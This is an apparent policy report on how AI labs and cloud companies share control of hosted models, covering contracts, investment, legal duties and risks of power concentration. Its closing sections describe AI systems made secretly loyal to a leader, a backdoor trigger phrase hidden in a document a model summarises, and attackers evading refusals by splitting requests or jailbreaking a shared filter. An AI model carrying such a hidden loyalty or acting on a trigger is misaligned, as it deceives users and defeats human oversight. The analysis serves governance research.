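OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had bypassed it. In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, which some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving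 strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw disputed this when the newspaper asked. He said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 release in early 2023.

*The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, supports Kokotajlo. It says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and that nobody told OpenAI's directors. One of them heard about it from an employee who stopped them in a hallway after a board meeting. Kokotajlo's knowledge was second-hand, but Hagey's report that a director heard the news makes a misunderstanding by junior staff less likely.

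If these accounts are right, Microsoft tested an OpenAI model on the public before the agreed safety check. It could do this because it already had a working copy. The joint board could object, but it had no technical means of stopping the test and, by Kokotajlo's account, did not know about it. The April 2026 announcement does not mention the board, so it is unclear whether the board still has a role.

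### How OpenAI's models reached Bedrock

OpenAI began buying computing power from Microsoft's rivals before it could sell its main models through them. In summer 2025 it agreed to run some of its own services on Google's cloud, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). In February 2026 OpenAI made a much larger agreement with Amazon:

- Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.
- OpenAI planned to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium, the AI chip that Amazon designs.
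- AWS would be the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents.
- The two companies would build a service on Bedrock that lets agents keep track of their work from one step to the next.

The last two parts came close to what Microsoft had reserved for Azure. Microsoft made "some noises about disputing" the Amazon agreement, as Directions on Microsoft put it, but did not sue. At the time, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the Amazon agreement did not replace the one between them. Two months later they amended their own agreement so that OpenAI could sell everything on any cloud, and GPT-5.4 appeared on Bedrock in preview the next day.

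OpenAI's own terms apply on Bedrock but not on Azure, most likely because of when the deals were made. In 2019 OpenAI was a small laboratory with one large backer. By 2026 Amazon badly wanted models that its customers had been able to get only from Azure or OpenAI, so OpenAI could insist on being the seller.

### Anthropic kept the customer

Anthropic made its first agreement with Amazon in 2023, when Microsoft was already selling OpenAI's models. Amazon and Google both wanted a strong model to compete with Microsoft's offering, and Anthropic took money from both. Anthropic could probably get better terms than OpenAI had in 2019 because neither cloud company was its only option.

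Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, includes a plan to "establish direct contractual relationships with our customers while paying a fee to each CSP" (cloud service provider), as quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. Reuters calculated that the fee in 2025 came to about 16 cents of each dollar customers spent on Claude through Amazon and Google, 龙 reports.

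Anthropic counts the full price a cloud customer pays for its models as revenue and lists the cloud company's share as a sales cost. It says this is because it is the main party to the sale, responsible for the price and for delivering the service. OpenAI reportedly told investors and staff that this method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that US accounting rules permit both this method and counting only what the lab keeps.

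Anthropic is the main party in the accounts and, under the contractual powers described earlier, can question Bedrock customers and suspend them. OpenAI has no published equivalent of these powers on Azure. Being the main party in the accounts does not give Anthropic access to Bedrock's machines.

The cloud companies receive some customers' payments before Anthropic does. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it. Amazon may also choose how it is repaid when $6.2 billion of its older loans to Anthropic fall due. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), it could keep payments it would otherwise make to Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. Anthropic's debt would fall by the same amount, but it would have less cash coming in.

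### What Amazon's and Google's money bought

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026. Google had put in about $23 billion before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and bought about $10 billion more at the offering price. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Amazon's stake after the offering at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Amazon also has loans that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all into shares, but a cap on its ownership prevents it from converting them.

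According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares belong to a special class, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that can vote only where the law requires it. If Amazon sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become ordinary voting shares. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

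A contract can give an investor influence without voting rights. The most detailed public evidence on such contracts comes from the US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to hand over information about their partnerships, which then involved more than $20 billion of investment. FTC staff published their findings a year later.

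FTC staff found that the cloud companies had "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" over the labs "to varying degrees" (quoted in *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships*, 2025). Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement* also lists significant rights to equity and a share of revenue. The labs had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The agreements could also give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that other companies could not get.

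These powers matter because a lab that has to consult its host before a major decision gives the host early warning and a chance to object, and an exclusivity clause can keep the lab off other clouds. But the staff were studying competition, and the published findings do not describe any cloud company as having the right to change what a model refuses to do. The findings also cover only the contracts of 2024. Since then, the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement has changed twice, and Amazon and Google have both signed new financing agreements with Anthropic.

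Anthropic published parts of those newer agreements in October. The conditions in them concern business performance:

- Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.
- Google's agreement included up to $20 billion more, tied to Anthropic's revenue and to its contracts with other computing suppliers. Google can delay the money that depends on revenue. Its $10 billion share purchase in November reduced the amount available.

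Neither condition mentions refusals, filters or usage policies. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found large parts of the commercial terms blacked out, including prices, revenue targets and capacity figures. US rules allow a company to black out only information that is not material to investors, and a cloud company's veto over Claude's behaviour would be hard to call immaterial. A larger gap is that the 33 exhibits Rijo lists include no agreement for selling Claude on Bedrock or Vertex AI. A clause about filters or withdrawal would most likely be in such an agreement.

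Investing in a lab does not seem to give a host control over how the lab's models behave. In June, Anthropic required Bedrock customers to share their Fable 5 traffic despite Amazon's $18 billion investment, which damaged one of Bedrock's main selling points. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, yet Amazon's customers accept OpenAI's terms. In April 2026, Microsoft lost its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, although it kept its whole 27% stake in the company.

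Microsoft's money helped it get its licence. An investor can ask for control of the technology in return for its money, and a lab with no other backer may have to agree. The investor can also have influence that isn't written into any contract, since a lab that hopes for another $15 billion has a reason to avoid quarrels with it. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as the FTC's chair, told Axios in November that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

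### Chips and minimum payments

A lab can refuse an investor's next cheque more easily than it can do without chips. Anthropic has promised large sums to all three cloud companies:

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Contract runs to |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $121.3 billion | July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 |

Anthropic owes these amounts "regardless of actual usage". If spread evenly, the Google and Amazon minimums alone would be about $27.5 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Zinner reports that Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, although it can cancel Microsoft capacity that never arrives.

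Anthropic could stop using Amazon's chips after a dispute, but it would still have to pay for them. Amazon could more easily favour someone else. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that cloud companies may put their own needs first, or those of "competitors in which they have invested". Amazon's plans for OpenAI are an example.

Anthropic has reduced this risk by running Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which it manages as a single pool. It also rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI under contracts that either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in early 2027. If one supplier delivered less than expected, Anthropic could move some of the work to another.

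The suppliers also depend on Anthropic. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion at the offering price, and Google's about $147 billion. A host that crippled Claude would damage its own investment and one of its biggest computing customers.

Even if a supplier used its chips as a threat, it could only make Claude slower, more expensive or unavailable to some customers. To get a particular refusal removed, it would have to persuade Anthropic to retrain the model. Microsoft, by contrast, can change the filter on OpenAI's models itself at any time.

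### Google as both lab and host

Google has no outside lab to bargain with over Gemini. It trains the model, runs it, sets the filter's limits, writes the usage policy and decides when to retire it. Google designs its own AI chips, known as TPUs, so it does not have to rent them from a competitor. If the people who train Gemini disagree with the people who sell it, Google's chief executive can settle the matter.

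Google has a conflict of interest when it hosts Claude, because its own Gemini models compete for many of the same business customers. Amazon has the same conflict because it sells its own Nova models, and Microsoft develops models too. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", and warns that they may also learn things about its operations that would help their own products.

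Google can benefit even when a customer chooses Claude over Gemini, because it collects a fee on the sale, rents Anthropic the chips and owns part of the company. This gives it a reason to keep Claude working well, and there is no public sign that it has weakened Claude to help Gemini. It could still favour Gemini without changing Claude's answers, for example by having its sales staff recommend Gemini first.

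### Does selling on several clouds free the lab?

Anthropic sells Claude on all three major clouds, so it does not depend on any one of them to reach customers. If Google dropped Claude, a company could still buy it from Amazon, Microsoft or Anthropic. A host that demanded weaker safeguards would know that Anthropic could refuse and sell elsewhere.

But Anthropic has also come to depend more on the cloud companies. Their share of its revenue rose from 32% in 2024 to 47% in 2025. Lichtenberg, using the final prospectus, gives 44% for the first nine months of 2026. The half-year figure was 48%, which implies that the share fell in the third quarter. (McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, gives 48% for the nine months, but apparently took the half-year figure from the earlier filing.) No single customer accounted for more than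 10% of revenue in those nine months, so losing a large customer would hurt Anthropic much less than losing a large cloud company.

Each additional host also has its own machines, release schedule and rules. Selling on more clouds did not shorten Anthropic's wait for Amazon and Google to support its looser safeguards for security professionals.

OpenAI gained more from a second cloud because it had so little say on Azure, its first. But the second cloud did not change Azure, where Microsoft kept its powers after April. The Pentagon could just as easily have made its early use of Azure OpenAI if OpenAI had also been selling on Bedrock then.

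OpenAI's arrival on Bedrock may also have weakened Anthropic's position with Amazon. If Anthropic withdrew Claude after a dispute over safeguards, some Bedrock customers would follow it to another platform. Others, especially those with AWS spending commitments to use up, could now switch to GPT-6 Astra without leaving Bedrock, so Amazon would keep their business.

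## Whom does the law hold responsible, the lab or the cloud company?

The law mostly holds the lab responsible. The European Union, California and New York all place their duties for frontier models on the company that trained the model. A cloud company that only serves someone else's model has very few duties under any of these laws. OpenAI may therefore have to report a disaster that began on Azure, even though it can't see the traffic there. Microsoft can see that traffic but has no such duty to report.

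### What the EU requires of a provider

The EU's AI Act calls models such as GPT and Claude "general-purpose AI models" and regulates their providers. A provider is a company that develops such a model, or has one developed for it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must keep technical documentation for the regulator, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

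Providers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine these providers, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

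A lab still has these duties when it sells its model through a cloud company. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a first release through a cloud service as placing a model on the market. A developer that uploads its model to another company's repository is still the provider. OpenAI is therefore the provider of GPT-6 Astra on Azure, despite the "Azure OpenAI" label, because Microsoft neither developed the model nor commissioned it.

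When a cloud company runs the model, the lab can meet its duty to protect the hardware only by choosing a careful host and putting security requirements in the contract.

A host that only offers the model has no duties for it under the Act, but it does have duties for its own products. If Microsoft built software on GPT to rank job applicants, it would be the provider of that software, which the Act classes as high-risk. If a lab explicitly excludes use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider too, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Other EU laws cover the host's handling of personal data and the security of its cloud, but they don't make the host responsible for what a customer does with a model's advice.

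### When a host modifies the model

A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it makes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", in the Commission's words, which PYMNTS quotes. The Commission measures this mainly by computing power:

computing power used for the modification > 1/3 × computing power used to train the original

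Labs rarely publish how much compute they used to train the original model. If the modifier can't know that figure, the guidelines substitute a third of the Act's threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^18 operations, less than 1/500,000 of the threshold. Even a company that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own modification, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

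Computing power is a poor measure of how much a host can affect a model's safety. Microsoft can turn off the filter for a customer, or add a safety prompt to Grok, without any training. Fine-tuning that uses little compute could also remove many of a model's refusals. The Commission has some room to act in such a case because the compute threshold is only an "indicative criterion", as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out. The guidelines are non-binding, although Slaughter and May expects them to guide enforcement (*Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). But turning off a filter doesn't modify the model, so it would be hard to apply the rule to a host that does this.

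### Can a host be a "developer" in California or New York?

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *California SB 53* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI legislation, defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, which is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

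Serving a model isn't training one, so a host is not a developer on this definition. There are three ways it might become one:

- It trains frontier models itself. Google presumably qualifies because of Gemini, but a developer has to report incidents involving "its" frontier models, which would not naturally include Claude on Vertex AI.
- It "initiated the training". This would cover a host that commissioned a model. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic, but that is a long way from starting a particular training run.
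- It fine-tunes a lab's model. The law adds the computing power for fine-tuning to that of the original training, so the result could count as a frontier model. However, a developer must also have used, or intend to use, that much computing power itself. A host that fine-tuned GPT on a few million words would not have done so.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

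The penalty clause in the amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) might apply to cloud hosts. The bill requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, but the penalty clause covers "any person" who "develops, deploys, or operates" a large frontier model without a current disclosure. AWS operates Claude on Bedrock, so the clause could cover it. The better reading is narrower, because the clause refers to a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large developers. If Anthropic has filed, AWS should face no penalty. The fine is $1,000 a day, which is small for either company.

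The definition of developer also affects which employees the law protects when they report a danger. SB 53 protects a developer's safety staff from retaliation if they warn the authorities that the developer's activities pose a catastrophic risk. On Bedrock, the people who read suspicious Claude traffic work for AWS. They would be warning about Anthropic's model, so SB 53 probably wouldn't protect them, though California's general whistleblower law might.

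### A poisoning on Azure

Suppose Microsoft allows a chemical testing firm to turn off the content filter for an OpenAI model on Azure. One of the firm's employees gets past the model's trained refusals, obtains expert help that isn't publicly available, and makes a toxic gas. The employee releases the gas, seriously injuring 60 people.

In California this is a critical safety incident because a frontier model gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon that seriously injured more than 50 people. OpenAI must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are still in imminent danger, OpenAI must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

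But OpenAI may discover its model's role only when the police or a journalist calls. Microsoft could find out much sooner from its abuse monitoring. SB 53 does not require Microsoft to tell the state or OpenAI, although Microsoft could use the law's public reporting channel. If the gas had injured 40 people and killed nobody, OpenAI would not have had to report it either.

New York's deadline is shorter. From January, OpenAI would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo that accompanied the governor's signing of the original law in December 2025. The memo allowed for a developer's limited knowledge of a model that an unaffiliated company had modified. The amending bill has no such clause, but the clause wouldn't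 have covered this case, because Microsoft turned off a filter without modifying the model.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Who may be fined under the law | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if the attack were in Europe | OpenAI | Without undue delay | OpenAI | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | OpenAI | 15 days from discovery | OpenAI | $1 million per violation |
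| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | OpenAI | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | OpenAI | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The injuries alone do not expose OpenAI to a fine in either state. It would have to break a duty, for example by failing to report or by not following its own published framework. If that framework relied on Azure's filter as a safeguard, California's attorney general could argue that OpenAI violated the framework once Microsoft turned the filter off. OpenAI would answer that Microsoft made that decision. The law doesn't settle who is right, so a lab is safest if it assesses its model as if the host's filter did not exist.

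Anthropic has the same legal duty on Foundry and Bedrock. On Foundry, its own staff review flagged content, so it might discover the employee's plan itself, but on Bedrock it would depend on AWS to do so.

None of these laws compensates the victims. SB 53 doesn't impose "downstream liability" on developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. New York rules out private lawsuits under the RAISE Act and lets OpenAI argue that someone else, such as Microsoft, was responsible.

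The victims could still sue under ordinary negligence law. The employee and the firm are the obvious defendants, but Microsoft would also have to explain why it approved the firm. In the refusals that applicants have made public, it cited the applicants' commercial status. None of the three laws specifies what a host must check before turning off a filter, so a court would have to decide how much care was reasonable. This is the most serious gap, because the company that removed the safeguard had no specific duty when doing so.

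### Proposals to verify foreign customers

The US government's main attempt to put duties on cloud companies focused on identifying their customers. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 called for the companies to also report foreigners who train powerful models on American machines.

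In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to carry out both Trump's 2021 order and Biden's later one. Cloud companies would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report training runs that could produce a model useful for cyberattacks. Commerce had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Trump's 2021 order remained in place.

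Even if Commerce had adopted the rule, buying access to a hosted model probably wouldn't have triggered the check. The rule covered services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined", such as rented servers, and someone who sends prompts to Claude on Bedrock isn't running their own software. Many of these customers also rent servers from the same cloud, so they would have been checked anyway.

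Identity checks might have slowed the campaign to copy Claude, because it relied on fraudulent accounts, but they would not have helped against the poisoning, because Microsoft knew who its customer was.

### The bills before Congress

Congress has not filled these gaps. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares three major proposals on frontier AI that were pending in early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models.

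The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the easiest to judge because it has a full text. The July version, which its sponsors have since revised, again defines a developer as the company that trained the model. It counts unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, while California and New York require an injury or death. If a thief copied Claude's weights from AWS, the incident would therefore count, but the bill makes the developer, Anthropic, responsible for reporting it, even though AWS would probably know first.

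The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes duties for "frontier labs", civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but does not mention cloud companies. According to Transformer, the bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would help a company if an AI agent broke into its systems without being told to. It probably wouldn't help the victims of the gas, since the model did what the employee wanted.

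The third proposal is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Transformer reports that it would require government approval before an advanced model is released. This would affect hosts indirectly, because they could not offer a model that the lab was not allowed to release.

Other drafts differ on who should carry the duties. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes a June draft that leaves most companies deploying AI outside its direct scope. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate model development. SB 53 and the RAISE Act appear to be such laws.

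Two proposals could affect hosts more. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September, Senate negotiators wanted to give AI firms a duty of care. If "AI firms" included hosts, a court could ask whether Microsoft had acted reasonably when it approved the chemical firm. A Senate bill reproduced by congress.wiki would have officials draw up proposals for continuous monitoring of "cloud-computing deployments".

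### The case for regulating through the cloud

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments should make much more use of cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries, meaning private companies that help the state apply its rules. Banks already do this when they check customers for signs of money laundering. The paper proposes four roles for cloud companies: securing AI systems, keeping records for governments, verifying what customers are doing, and acting against those who break the rules.

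The argument rests on what cloud companies already know. They can estimate a customer's use of computing power from their own records:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40% of their capacity for 90 days. That comes to about 3 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below California's for a frontier model. The cloud company can work this out without looking at the customer's data. Heim and colleagues argue that the company can usually tell training from inference in a similar way.

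Measuring a customer's use of computing power works for finding an undeclared training run. It is much less useful for detecting misuse of a hosted model, because a request for a poison recipe uses about as much computing power as a request for a cake recipe. For that, the host has to examine the prompts or the customer's pattern of behaviour.

Before chatbots became popular, Jennifer Cobbe, Jatinder Singh and their colleagues studied that problem in "AI as a service", which then meant ready-made tools, such as face recognition, that companies rented from a cloud. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020), by Javadi, Cloete and colleagues including Cobbe and Singh, proposed that providers look for patterns of use that suggest abuse. For instance, an account that suddenly sends thousands of strangers' faces to a recognition service might be running a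 surveillance operation.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Service*, a 2021 paper by Cobbe and Singh, argues that under EU law cloud companies often share responsibility with the customer as joint controllers, because they help decide how and why the data is used. The companies usually present themselves as mere data processors. The paper also argues that they lack the legal protection that shields some internet intermediaries from liability for their customers' illegal acts. If that is right, European law may already hold hosts more responsible than the AI Act suggests, but the argument concerns the services of 2021, and courts would have to apply it to today's.

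There are good objections to giving hosts a bigger role. The most obvious is privacy, and customers' reaction to the 30-day rule for Fable 5 shows how strongly they feel about it. A host that had to report suspicious customers to the government would also have a reason to report too many, because it would be penalized for missing a real case but not for reporting an innocent customer.

The rules could also hurt competition. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which already dominate the market, could afford large compliance departments, but a small cloud company might not. More monitoring would also let the three companies see more of how customers use their rivals' models.

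The hosts also have a limited view, because attackers could still spread their work over several clouds, and anyone can run a public-weight model on their own machines, where no host monitors it.

These objections are much weaker against a duty to pass on what a host has already found than against a general duty to watch everyone. If Microsoft had confirmed the chemical firm's misuse, a rule requiring it to tell OpenAI and the state would have started OpenAI's 15 days immediately, without any new monitoring. The rule would not help with customers for whom Microsoft has also turned off storage and human review, unless the law limited those exemptions as well.

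## Does a second controller make abuse of power harder or easier?

A second controller makes abuse of power harder if a customer needs permission from both companies, and easier if the customer can choose the more permissive one. Neither arrangement does much to prevent abuse by the companies' own leaders, which is what researchers on concentrated power worry about most.

### Seizing power without many helpers

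People who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers to follow their orders and officials to process the arrests, any of whom might refuse or warn someone. If AI systems did this work and obeyed whoever controlled them, a small group could seize power with the help of far fewer people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applied this argument to totalitarian governments, which could use AI to watch a whole population without enlisting millions of citizens.

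Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, develops the argument in more detail. It describes three dangers:

- AI systems might openly obey one leader. An army in a hurry might buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.
- AI systems might be secretly loyal to someone. A chief executive whose AI workers build the next model could order them to hide a loyalty in it. Each generation could pass the loyalty on until an army bought one.
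- A few people might keep the strongest abilities in hacking, weapons design or political strategy to themselves.

Someone plotting a coup would not need to control a whole army. According to the report, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

In April 2025 the report said these dangers required capabilities far beyond those of AI at the time. The first two also require governments or armies to use AI widely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that anyone predicting a catastrophe from concentrated power must also explain how that power becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. Hadshar, quoted by Qureshi, answers that today's checks and balances evolved over centuries at human speed and may not work against a vast AI workforce.

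80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* presents the danger as serious but gives reasons why power might stay spread out. AI may not speed up AI research enough to give one developer a lasting lead. A plotter might also be afraid to rely on AI systems that could turn against the person using them.

Well over 100 organisations had Claude Mythos before the June order, so the forum post *The Coup That Arrived Early* goes too far when it argues that exclusive access to dangerous hacking abilities has already arrived with that model. Project Glasswing also did roughly what the Forethought report itself recommends, which is to give such abilities first to people who secure critical systems.

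The report pays little attention to cloud companies, but two of its footnotes favour having separate companies sell access to AI models. One encourages separate organisations that fine-tune models and sell access to them, and discourages AI companies from designing their own chips. The other covers a case where a government has merged AI development into a single project, and suggests licensing several private firms to sell access to its models. Both measures, according to the report, would spread decisions among more people. Bedrock fits this description fairly well when it sells Claude, but Google does not when it sells Gemini, because it does every part of the work itself.

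Adding a seller spreads decisions across more companies. This can make abuse of power harder if the seller's permission is needed in addition to the lab's, or easier if it replaces the lab's.

### Two vetoes or two routes

Suppose a ministry wants a model to help it choose which opposition organisers to arrest. Suppose also that the lab would refuse 90% of such requests, that the host would refuse 60%, and, for now, that the two companies decide independently. These percentages are invented for illustration.

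If both must agree, the share of bad requests that pass is:

(1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.04, or 4%

If either will do, a request fails only when both refuse it:

1 − (0.9 × 0.6) = 0.46, or 46%

With the lab alone, 10% would pass. Compared with that, adding the same fairly careless host cuts the abuse by more than half in one arrangement and more than quadruples it in the other.

| Model and platform | Whose permission the customer needs |
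|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock or the Google-managed service | Both companies', because both sets of terms apply |
| Mythos on a cloud | Both companies', because the customer needs a place on Anthropic's list and an account the host has enabled |
| Grok on Azure | Microsoft's, with xAI's policy also in the contract |
| OpenAI's models, for a customer free to choose a platform | Either Microsoft's on Azure, or OpenAI's elsewhere |

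A host can block a customer only on its own platform. If AWS refused the ministry, the ministry could try to buy Claude directly from Anthropic, and would then need only Anthropic's permission. The chance of getting Claude is therefore about 10% for a customer who can buy elsewhere, and 4% for one tied to a single cloud by procurement rules or a spending commitment.

OpenAI's position is weaker because customers can use its models through Azure without its permission. The Pentagon's reported tests in 2023 are the clearest example of a customer using a route where the lab's rule did not apply. The refusals OpenAI trained into its models still apply on every route, so the model might refuse the ministry's request. But the ministry could split the job into mundane questions about addresses and travel habits, which a model has little reason to refuse.

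A veto also helps only if the lab has enough information to know when to use it. Anthropic can turn away a Bedrock customer whose name or stated purpose looks suspicious, but it does not see the prompts. If the ministry signed up as a statistics office, Anthropic might have no reason to refuse. Nearly all the protection would then come from AWS and from Claude's training. If the lab in the example refuses nobody, the chance of success is 40%, even though the contract still gives the lab a veto.

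Vetoes also block some honest customers. Suppose the lab wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests and the host independently refuses 10%. If both must agree, 85.5% of legitimate requests pass, compared with 99.5% if approval from either is enough. The refused customer might be an election monitor or an opposition party, and a company could refuse one on purpose. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that concentrated power does most harm when people cannot understand a decision, negotiate over it, change providers or get it reviewed. The startups that Microsoft turned down as "Unmanaged" had trouble with most of these, but they could change providers. A second route to the model therefore protects customers from a company that abuses its power to refuse them.

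### When the lab and the host give in together

The 4% figure assumes that the host's decisions are independent of the lab's. Out of 100 bad requests, the lab allows 10 and the host allows 40. If those 40 include all 10 that the lab allows, then 10% pass, the same as without the host's veto.

Outside pressure can have a similar effect. Suppose that in one case out of ten, a government leans on both companies and both give in, while the other nine cases go as before:

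0.1 + (0.9 × 0.04) = 0.136, or 13.6%

That is more than three times the original figure, although neither company has become any more careless in the other cases.

It is reasonable to assume that the lab and the host decide independently when the customer is an ordinary fraudster, who can't put pressure on Anthropic or Amazon, but much less so when the customer is a head of state. The labs and hosts discussed here are mostly American companies under the same government, and in June both Anthropic and OpenAI restricted models when that government intervened. The lab and the host also both lose revenue when they refuse a large customer, and Amazon has a further financial interest as a major shareholder in Anthropic. The two vetoes are therefore least reliable against the people best placed to stage a coup.

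The lab and the host can also share a technical weakness. If the host relies on a filter that the lab supplied, a jailbreak that gets past it defeats both companies' defences.

The companies sometimes act separately. Amazon reported the flaw in Fable 5 despite its stake in Anthropic, and Microsoft cut services to an Israeli military unit without public prompting from a lab. These cases support the view in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a host can be a useful check. They are weaker evidence that a host would check an abuse the US government wanted to continue, because in June Amazon was helping officials restrict a model, and the Israeli unit belonged to a foreign government.

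Forethought recommends that contracts between AI companies and governments let each side veto especially dangerous deployments. It argues that a government cannot rewrite such terms alone. But a lab cannot switch off a model on an isolated government cloud, so it would need the host or a court to enforce its veto.

80,000 Hours warns that government supervision of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so. A reader of *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the LessWrong forum, described a cynical version in which leaders use the risk as a reason to install their own allies at the labs. They could do the same at a cloud company. Approval from a host that owes its position to the government would not be an independent check.

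### What a lab's leaders could do unobserved

A lab's leaders could do very little inside a service like Bedrock. Anthropic's chief executive cannot log in to read a customer's prompts, or quietly give one customer a different model, because AWS runs the machines and installs each version. An executive who used Bedrock through a front company would leave records with AWS like any other customer. Foundry limits Anthropic's leaders less in this respect because Anthropic runs the service there.

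The lab's leaders have much more freedom before they hand the model over. If they had trained a secret loyalty into it, AWS would install that loyalty with the rest of the model, and they would not need access to the machines to use it. For example, they might train the model to respond to a particular phrase, which someone could hide in a document that a customer later asked it to summarise.

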